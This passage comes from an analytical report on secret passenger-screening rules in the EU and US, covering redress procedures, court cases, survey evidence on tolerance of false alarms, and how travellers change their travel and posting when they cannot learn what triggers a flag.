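American border officers may question travellers and carry out routine searches without suspecting them of anything, so a passenger selected by a bad rule usually cannot argue that the officer lacked a reason. Lawsuits have focused on the No Fly List, which can keep people from flying altogether.

The public record on targeting rules consists largely of exemptions. When DHS exempted parts of ATS from the Privacy Act in 2010, the exemptions covered access to the rules and risk analyses, the right to correct these records, the duty to keep records accurate and the act's provisions on civil lawsuits. The department argued that disclosure could reveal an investigation and that correcting records on request would force it to reinvestigate continually. It also said it could not vouch for data from other agencies.

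The first argument is reasonable for a person under investigation. The last works against the department, because an agency needs outside correction more when it relies on records it cannot vouch for. Commenters complained that they could not challenge errors they could not see. DHS replied that travellers can obtain and correct their own PNR, but that would not help Marina, whose booking was accurate.

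When a commenter doubted that algorithms could make accurate security judgements, DHS replied that ATS only supports decisions and that a trained officer takes any legal action. This resembles the CJEU's reliance on human review, but the American safeguard rests mainly on the agency's own procedures. DHS noted that people can ask a court to review most CBP enforcement actions, including those that begin with ATS, but it is rarely worth going to court over an hour of questioning.

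Travellers who keep having trouble can apply to the DHS Traveler Redress Inquiry Program (DHS TRIP). The department checks whether a record is wrong or belongs to somebody with a similar name, then sends a letter and a redress number for future bookings. In the letter, DHS tells most applicants that it has reviewed their case and made any necessary corrections, without confirming or denying that they are on a watchlist. Rahinah Ibrahim received a similar reply from TSA in 2006. Applying may resolve a problem caused by a shared name, but a traveller who matched a rule cannot tell whether anything has changed.

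In *Latif v. Holder* (2014), thirteen people whom the government had kept off flights challenged this procedure. A federal judge in Oregon ruled that it violated their constitutional right to due process because it gave them neither notice of their status nor reasons they could answer. She ordered the government to create a new procedure. Since 2015, US citizens and permanent residents who cannot board because of the No Fly List have been able to learn whether they are on it. They can then request an unclassified summary of the reasons and submit a reply, and the head of TSA makes the final decision. The government may withhold some or all of the reasons on security grounds. In *Kashem v. Barr* (2019), a federal appeals court found the revised procedure adequate for the remaining plaintiffs.

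The improvement covers only a small group. Foreign visitors, people on the Selectee List and passengers who matched a targeting rule still receive the uninformative letter. The difference is partly because a ban on flying does much more harm than a longer search. But no agency had previously suspected the passengers who match a rule, and they have the least chance to explain themselves.

*FBI v. Fikre* (2024) concerned another way an agency can keep its reasons from a court. Yonas Fikre, a US citizen, alleged that FBI agents had offered to get him off the No Fly List if he became an informant. The government removed him in 2016, while his lawsuit was under way, and argued that this left the court nothing to decide. An official declared that the government would not list him again based on the information it then had.

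The Supreme Court unanimously let the case continue. The government had not shown that the dispute was over, because its declaration did not rule out relisting Fikre if he did something similar, such as attending a particular mosque. The justices did not decide whether the original listing was lawful or whether Fikre could see the evidence. Still, the ruling makes it harder for an agency to end a lawsuit by deleting a name before a court has examined the reasons for the listing.

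### The two systems compared

The table compares the rules for passengers whose data a PIU processes with those for passengers whom TSA or CBP screens. Refusals of entry and of visas follow separate procedures in both systems.

| | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | No notice of a match. Travellers usually learn of it only if someone stops them | No notice of a rule match. US citizens and permanent residents refused boarding can learn whether they are on the No Fly List |
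| Reasons | Enough to understand how the criteria work, but not necessarily the criteria | An unclassified summary for some people on the No Fly List. No right to the reasons for a rule match |
| Human review | The PIU must review a match before passing it on | CBP reviews matches under its own procedures. TSA can act on an automated match |
| Correction | Rights to see and correct data, which states may restrict. A supervisory authority can inspect the criteria | Travellers can see and correct their PNR and apply to DHS TRIP. Rules and risk analyses are exempt |
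| Court access | Judges must be able to examine the criteria. So must the traveller, except where state security is at risk | Courts can review No Fly listings and most enforcement actions, but the government may withhold secret evidence |

European law gives travellers more protection at every stage except notice, where American citizens and residents on the No Fly List are better off. But much of the European column is based on a single judgment about the directive as a whole, and the column describes what authorities must do rather than what they have done. The American rules on notice and reasons came from lawsuits by people challenging their own listings, so they suit passengers on a list much better than passengers who matched a rule.

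Marina could ask for her booking data in both Portugal and the United States. In Portugal she could also ask the data-protection authority to check the rule that had matched her, but she would need some reason to suspect that the rule existed. In the United States she could apply to DHS TRIP, but the reply would not mention the organiser's telephone number.

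## How travellers behave when they cannot learn what triggers a flag

Marina may have to fly to New York again for next year's trade fair. The DHS TRIP letter did not mention the organiser's telephone number, so she has to guess whether to change anything before she goes. She might approve of passenger screening in general, tell a pollster that she will never visit the United States again, and then book the flight. Researchers therefore have to distinguish between what people think of screening, what they say they will do and what they do.

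### How many false alarms Finns would accept

The most detailed evidence on attitudes comes from Finland. In April 2023 Wernick and colleagues surveyed 1,550 adults, chosen from a market-research firm's internet panel to match the population by sex, age and region. They randomly assigned 772 people to questions about air travel and 778 to the same questions about ferries.

Each respondent read a story about 200 passengers on one departure. Software had flagged some of them, and the police had examined their personal information. The police kept any real criminal threats (between zero and four people) from boarding. The other flagged passengers, between one and 30, were innocent and boarded without knowing about the flag or the police check. Both numbers varied from one respondent to another. Respondents then chose whether to prioritise identifying criminals, even if that meant more false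 alarms, or protecting innocent passengers' privacy, even if that meant fewer alerts about real threats.

Most people would find it hard to name an acceptable number of false alarms, so the researchers inferred a range from each choice. If someone saw ten false alarms, they assumed that her limit was between 10 and 200 if she chose security, and between 0 and 10 if she chose privacy. One answer is not very informative, but a regression on all the ranges together can estimate where people's limits lie.

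| | False alarms tolerated per 200 passengers | 95% confidence interval | Share of passengers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air, everyone | 25.8 | 23.2 to 28.5 | 12.9% |
| Air, women | 29.4 | 25.8 to 33.0 | 14.7% |
| Air, men | 22.9 | 19.9 to 25.8 | 11.4% |
| Sea, everyone | 22.1 | 19.6 to 24.6 | 11.1% |
| Sea, women | 24.9 | 21.8 to 28.1 | 12.5% |
| Sea, men | 19.4 | 16.6 to 22.2 | 9.7% |

The article's introduction gives 14.7 percent for air and 9.7 percent for sea. The air figure covers only women asked about flying and the sea figure only men asked about ferries, so comparing them exaggerates the difference between the two kinds of travel. The pooled figures are 12.9 percent for air and 11.1 percent for sea.

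In the researchers' model, 12.9 percent is the midpoint, so about half of Finns would tolerate fewer false alarms and half would tolerate more. It is still very high compared with the 0.59 percent of passengers that software at Europe's PIUs flagged in 2019. Wernick and colleagues calculate that a system with the false alarm rate their respondents tolerated would need about 140,000 manual checks a day across the EU.

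People might not accept so many false alarms in practice. The number of real threats in the story had no detectable effect on respondents' answers. Someone weighing security against privacy should accept more false alarms when the police have caught four dangerous people than when they have caught none. Many respondents may instead have chosen the priority they generally prefer and paid little attention to the numbers.

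The story also made a false alarm almost harmless by assuming that the police always recognise an innocent passenger and clear her before departure, which the researchers acknowledge is the best case. Unlike Marina, nobody in the story missed a flight or had to answer questions. Elsewhere in the survey, people found it more acceptable for police to stop flagged passengers at an airport than at a ferry terminal, but this difference disappeared when the stop would make the passenger miss the departure.

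Most respondents were probably judging something they expected to happen to other people. They took an average of 1.5 trips a year by the kind of transport they were asked about, and only 2.1 percent, or about 33 people, said they belonged to an ethnic group that suffers discrimination in Finland. That is too few to show whether people who expect to attract suspicion would set a lower limit. Finns also have unusually high trust in their police, and Finland has the second-lowest level of perceived corruption in the world. The same survey could produce a much lower figure in a country where many people distrust the police.

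### Guessing at the trigger

A traveller who is given no reason for a stop has to guess one from what she remembers. Suppose Marina is stopped because an organiser booked her ticket and the organiser's number is in her reservation. She does not know this, but she remembers a Turkish stamp in her passport, a new laptop and a political joke she posted online. She deletes the joke and flies again six months later, this time on a ticket she booked herself. She is not stopped, because the organiser's number is no longer in her reservation, but she could reasonably conclude that deleting the joke made the difference.

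When stops are rare, travellers can easily mistake a useless change in behaviour for one that works. If a traveller has a 2 percent chance of being stopped on any trip, she has a 98 percent chance of completing her next trip without a stop even if the change she made had no effect. She would have to compare thousands of trips to tell such a change from one that halved her risk. She may tell colleagues what "worked", and some of them will copy her and appear to succeed too.

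People with much better information also guess wrong. When Rahinah Ibrahim's daughter could not board her flight to the trial, the family's lawyers first blamed the No Fly List, although the cause was a different record. Authorities cannot correct such mistakes if they refuse to confirm or deny anything. A traveller can therefore go on avoiding a country, a friend or a subject for years even though no rule ever targeted it. She gives up something she was entitled to do, without making anyone safer.

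An optional question on the American ESTA form has had a similar effect. Since 2016 the form, which is for visitors from the 42 visa-waiver countries, has asked about social-media accounts. According to Thubron, in *US to demand five years of social media history from foreign travelers*, CBP never explained how leaving the question blank would affect an application. The head of a visa-assistance company expected the government increasingly to see a refusal to answer as a sign that someone had something to hide. He was guessing too, but an applicant who believes him might give CBP information that she would otherwise have kept private.

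### A requirement that is still a proposal

In December 2025 CBP published a plan to make the question mandatory and to ask for five years of social media. CBP also wanted, where feasible, telephone numbers from the past five years, email addresses from the past ten, details of family members and more biometric data, including DNA. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal-policy institute that opposes the plan, says roughly 14.5 million people apply for an ESTA each year.

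A year later, the question was still optional. In *The ESTA social media requirement is still a proposal*, van der Velde (2026) checked CBP's website, the *Federal Register* and the White House budget office's records on 3 December 2026. CBP had proposed making the question mandatory in a notice about paperwork, but had not published the second notice that the normal procedure requires. An earlier attempt reached the second notice in February 2022, but CBP dropped the requirement after a 15-month review by the budget office.

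News reports often made the plan sound more final than it was. Computer Weekly's *The ethical challenges of America’s social media vetting policy* reported that the budget office had approved the notice through an emergency procedure, but van der Velde found no entry after March 2025 in that office's public history for the form. A traveller who relied on such reports could have deleted her accounts or cancelled a holiday because of a question she could leave blank.

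CBP has also described a narrower version. In May 2026 one of its officials told a travel-industry conference that the policy was "not focused on everyone". How much visitors had to disclose would depend on their other answers. This would spare many people the question, but it would also leave travellers guessing which answers lead to further questions. CNN had already reported in January, according to Antena 3's *Planul lui Trump de a verifica ce au postat viitorii turiști*, that CBP would not examine every applicant's online activity. Applicants would still not know whether CBP was examining theirs.

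People who need a visa already face stricter rules. The State Department has required nearly all visa applicants to list their social media accounts since 2019. Gokulan reports in *Applying for a US visa?* that from 1 October 2026 the department also required several more groups, including foreign journalists, to keep their profiles public. DHS has announced that it will count posts it considers anti-American against applicants for some immigration benefits. These applicants know that anti-American posts matter, but they may not know whether officials would object to a joke about the president or only to support for violence.

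### Not travelling

The best-known figures on avoidance come from *Planned U.S. Border Social Media Changes Could Reduce Visitor Spend* (2026), by the World Travel & Tourism Council (WTTC), which represents large travel companies. Between 23 December 2025 and 2 January 2026, WTTC surveyed 4,563 people online in nine visa-waiver countries who had travelled outside their region in the past five years. Two thirds had heard of the planned social media changes. If CBP introduced them, 34 percent said they would be somewhat or much less likely to visit the United States in the next two to three years, and 12 percent said they would be more likely.

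These are stated intentions, and "less likely" covers both someone whose chance of visiting falls from 10 to 8 percent and someone who cancels a booked trip. The survey also took place within weeks of the announcement, when the plan was in the news. Respondents could express disapproval without losing a deposit or missing a wedding, as someone who cancels a trip might.

WTTC combined the answers with past falls in arrivals after political and trade disputes. In its "high-impact" scenario, 23.7 percent fewer visitors would come from visa-waiver countries in 2026, a loss of about 4.7 million. The council has an interest in alarming figures because its members lose money when people stay at home. WTTC assumed in this scenario that the requirement would take effect, so readers cannot judge the forecast by actual arrivals in 2026.

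Visits to the United States from countries other than Canada and Mexico fell by 2.5 percent in 2025, according to the International Trade Administration, the US agency that publishes the data. *USA : les arrivées de voyageurs français toujours en chute libre*, published by TourMaG, reports that these visits fell by another 5.8 percent in the first ten months of 2026, and by 15.2 percent among residents of France. These figures do not show why fewer people visited.

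The social-media plan does not explain the timing of the decline in U.S. inbound tourism well. Hospitality Today's *U.S. inbound tourism decline continues into 2026* (2026) describes January 2026 as the ninth monthly fall in a row, so the decline began about seven months before CBP published the plan, and the plan cannot have started it. In February, when the plan was still recent, overseas arrivals rose by 0.8 percent, according to the International Inbound Travel Association's *NTTO*. The decline was steeper later in the year, reaching 6.5 percent in May and 7.0 percent in July, and the plan may have contributed to that.

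Canadians do not normally need an ESTA, yet their visits to the United States fell by 22 percent in 2025, according to Afar, so something other than the ESTA form kept many of them away. An industry representative told the magazine that, excluding Canadians, the total number of foreign visitors would have risen by about 1 percent.

Comparing countries for 2026 gives a less clear answer. The October figures in the table are from TourMaG, and those for the first nine months are from Caribbean News Digital's *Las llegadas internacionales a EE.UU. caen un 5.7%*.

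| Country of residence | In the visa-waiver programme? | January to September 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | Yes | −15.3% | −14.4% |
| Germany | Yes | −14.9% | −5.2% |
| Spain | Yes | −5.0% | +0.3% |
| Japan | Yes | +1.7% | −10.3% |
| South Korea | Yes | −19.7% | −37.9% |
| India | No | −9.0% | −1.0% |
| Brazil | No | +1.3% | +3.8% |
| Colombia | No | +14.1% | +4.7% |

TourMaG lists 27 countries for October. Combined arrivals from the 13 in the visa-waiver programme fell by about 11 percent, and those from the other 14 fell by about 1 percent. This is what one would expect if the plan had frightened people off. But South Korea accounts for more than a third of the first group's fall, and the Chuseok holiday probably distorts its figure, because the holiday was in early October in 2025 and in late September in 2026. Without South Korea, the first group's fall is about 8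 percent.

The remaining difference may also have other causes. Most of the visa-waiver countries on the list are in Europe, where residents had their own reasons to be angry with the US government. People in the other countries, who generally need a visa, had been listing their social-media accounts for years. The plan was also the same for every visa-waiver country, so it alone cannot explain why October arrivals fell by 17.2 percent from Ireland but rose slightly from Spain.

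Journalists and analysts offer many other explanations. TTG Italia's *Stati Uniti, turismo in rallentamento Le cifre del 2026* cites the strong dollar, immigration enforcement and stricter border checks. Lodging Magazine's *New Forecast Projects Drop in International Visitor Spending* reports an industry forecast that US travel prices would rise by 7.2 percent in 2026, twice as fast as prices in general. Fortune (2026) adds tariffs and President Trump's talk of invading Greenland. The US share of international travel had also fallen from 8.4 percent in 1996 to 4.9 percent in 2024, according to a Fortune (2026) article published two months earlier.

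Travellers' fear of officers is easy to confuse with fear of software. Fortune's article on the decline in tourism to the United States mentions a German tourist who crossed by land from Mexico and spent six weeks in a detention centre, partly in solitary confinement. Someone who stays at home after reading about that case fears what officials might do to her, whether or not software flags her. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Developments in International Tourism to the United States* lists such detentions alongside travel bans, visa bonds and the social-media plan as possible causes of the decline, but does not estimate how much each contributed.

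A survey experiment could separate these fears better than arrival figures can. Researchers could describe the same trip to everyone but randomly vary the price, whether software or an officer reviews the traveller's posts, and how often visitors are detained. The answers would still be stated intentions, but they would show which change puts people off most.

### Travelling differently

Some people who worry about a flag still travel, but choose another destination, route or way of booking. WTTC's respondents considered the American plan much more intrusive than entry rules in the UK, Japan, Canada and western Europe, so those places would be obvious alternatives for a holiday. Arrival statistics cannot show whether many people switched because of the plan, since a family that chose Greece over Florida may have had other reasons.

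Changes to routes and bookings are even harder to detect. The theory of strategic classification predicts that honest travellers will change details they believe look suspicious, but a traveller who pays by card because she fears cash would make her look like a smuggler leaves the same record as one who always pays by card. To detect the change, researchers would have to find that her bookings changed soon after she was stopped and rule out other reasons.

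TSA could study how being selected affects travellers' behaviour without adding new checks, because Secure Flight already selects some passengers at random. Randomly selected passengers should resemble everyone else on average, so if they later flew less often or booked differently from similar passengers who were not selected, the search would be the likely cause. To learn how much the missing explanation matters, TSA could tell a random half of these passengers that they were selected by chance, which would not reveal any targeting rule. However, the study would require TSA to track the later trips of people who had done nothing wrong, and that tracking would need legal and ethical review.

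Most of the evidence about travellers carrying extra documents is advice. The law firm's note on Mondaq about TSA's data sharing with ICE suggests that foreigners living in the United States consider carrying proof of their immigration status, including notices for pending applications, work permits and recent letters from an employer. It also advises employers to make sure that staff travel with copies. This advice does not show how many travellers follow it, or whether those who do were worried beforehand. An employee may carry the documents only because her human-resources department gave them to her.

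The lawyers' advice also mixes measures aimed at the software with measures aimed at the officer who acts on a match. Carrying documents may help a traveller convince the officer, but it cannot prevent the match, because the software compares names before she arrives. The lawyers' recommendation for the software is to keep names and other details consistent across passports, immigration files and reservations, since discrepancies can cause delays. An employer might do this ordinary record-keeping even if nobody feared a flag.

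In TravelPulse's *US Tourism Recovery Slows as International Arrivals Plummet in Late 2025*, a travel-industry source said corporate clients were concerned that officials would search their employees' devices for social-media content. These clients had not necessarily told employees to leave their laptops at home. Researchers could find out whether the concern had changed behaviour by surveying company travel policies and checking what employees carried. Even if employees did leave laptops behind, they might be responding to device searches by officers rather than to automated flags.

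Travellers can also join a trusted-traveller scheme such as PreCheck, in which they give the government more information and can expect less screening. In the Finnish survey, respondents asked about air travel were more willing than those asked about ferries to hand over extra data, such as social-media posts or card purchases, if it made security checks faster and more convenient. Because the question included this benefit, a positive answer doesn't show whether a respondent feared being flagged.

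Enrolment figures would be just as ambiguous, because one applicant may want to avoid another hour of questions while another is tired of taking her laptop out of her bag. If passengers chosen for a random search later enrolled much more often than similar passengers who had not been searched, this would suggest the search influenced them. A background check might still do little for someone like Marina, because the suspicious detail in her booking belonged to somebody else.

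### Posting less

Civil-liberties groups argue that people who expect officials to read their posts will write less, delete old posts or avoid certain contacts. Just Security's *The Government's Unexplained Reversal on Social Media Disclosure Requirements* (2026) makes this argument and adds that would-be readers of those posts also lose something. The article does not measure how many people have changed what they post. Its author works for the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech organisation that is suing the government for records about the policy.

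The Knight First Amendment Institute and the Brennan Center also represent two documentary-film organisations that challenged the 2019 visa requirement in court. The Brennan Center says it documented the chilling effect in that lawsuit. Statements from people who censored themselves can show that self-censorship happens and what those people gave up, but not how common it is, because lawyers look for people whom a policy has harmed. The institute reports that a federal appeals court held that the organisations lacked standing, meaning they were not entitled to bring the case. The ruling therefore does not settle whether the requirement silences anyone.

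Research on other kinds of surveillance makes the claim plausible. The legal scholar Jonathon Penney found that people viewed Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related topics less often after June 2013, when leaks revealed how widely American intelligence agencies monitored the internet. In an experiment by the communication researcher Elizabeth Stoycheff, some participants became less willing to express an unpopular opinion on Facebook after a reminder of government surveillance. Penney measured what people did but could not determine each reader's motive. Stoycheff could identify the cause because she controlled who saw the reminder, but she measured what people said they would do. Neither studied travellers, who may have more to lose from a single post if they have already paid for a flight.

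The 2019 requirement applied to people who needed a visa, while most short-stay visitors from visa-waiver countries could still leave the question blank. Researchers could therefore study travellers directly by comparing public posts from the two groups of countries before and after it began. If political posts declined only where people needed visas, and most sharply among those planning a trip to the United States, the requirement would be a likely cause. The researchers would have to collect posts as they appeared, or they would miss those that people later deleted.

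Self-censorship can also make the data less useful to the authorities. If cautious but harmless applicants delete all their posts, empty accounts become common among innocent people and reveal little. Officials who treat empty accounts as suspicious anyway will flag people who were only trying to avoid attention. The public does not know whether CBP does this, so an applicant cannot tell whether deleting her posts would help her, harm her or make no difference.

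### Whether uncertainty deters offenders

Secrecy about what triggers a flag may deter smugglers as well as honest travellers. A courier who does not know the triggers cannot be sure that any plan is safe, and may decide that the trip is not worth the risk. Statistics on searches and arrests would not show this benefit, because couriers who stay at home are never caught. If the benefit is large, it could outweigh the losses of honest travellers who needlessly give up a trip or a post.

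Random searches can make a courier unsure whether anyone will check him, while secret criteria can make him unsure what the authorities look for. Only secret criteria also leave honest travellers unsure what triggers a flag. Experiments are needed to measure how much deterrence an authority would lose by giving travellers a general reason for a stop.

A border agency could test deterrence with common offences such as carrying undeclared food. In randomly chosen months, it could publicise extra checks on certain routes without revealing the criteria. Every month, it would also search a random sample of all passengers to find out how many were carrying something. At Sydney in 2015, 6.5 percent were. To have a good chance of detecting a fall of one fifth, to 5.2 percent, staff would have to search about 5,000 passengers in the months with publicity and another 5,000 in the months without it.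 The agency would also need to watch neighbouring routes, because smugglers might switch airports instead of stopping. It should also count how many ordinary passengers stopped flying, to compare the benefit with the harm.

Terrorists are too rare for such a test, so claims about deterring them must rest on intelligence or on what captured plotters reveal about their plans. Officials have not published good evidence of this kind for social-media collection. CBP says its ESTA plan would protect Americans. In 2021, the White House office that reviews government forms rejected a similar requirement for 12 immigration forms because DHS had "not adequately demonstrated the practical utility" of the information. An intelligence official had written in an email, later obtained by the Knight institute through a lawsuit, that social-media identifiers "add no value" to visa screening. In February 2026,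 the same White House office approved a nearly identical requirement for immigration forms without publicly explaining what had changed.
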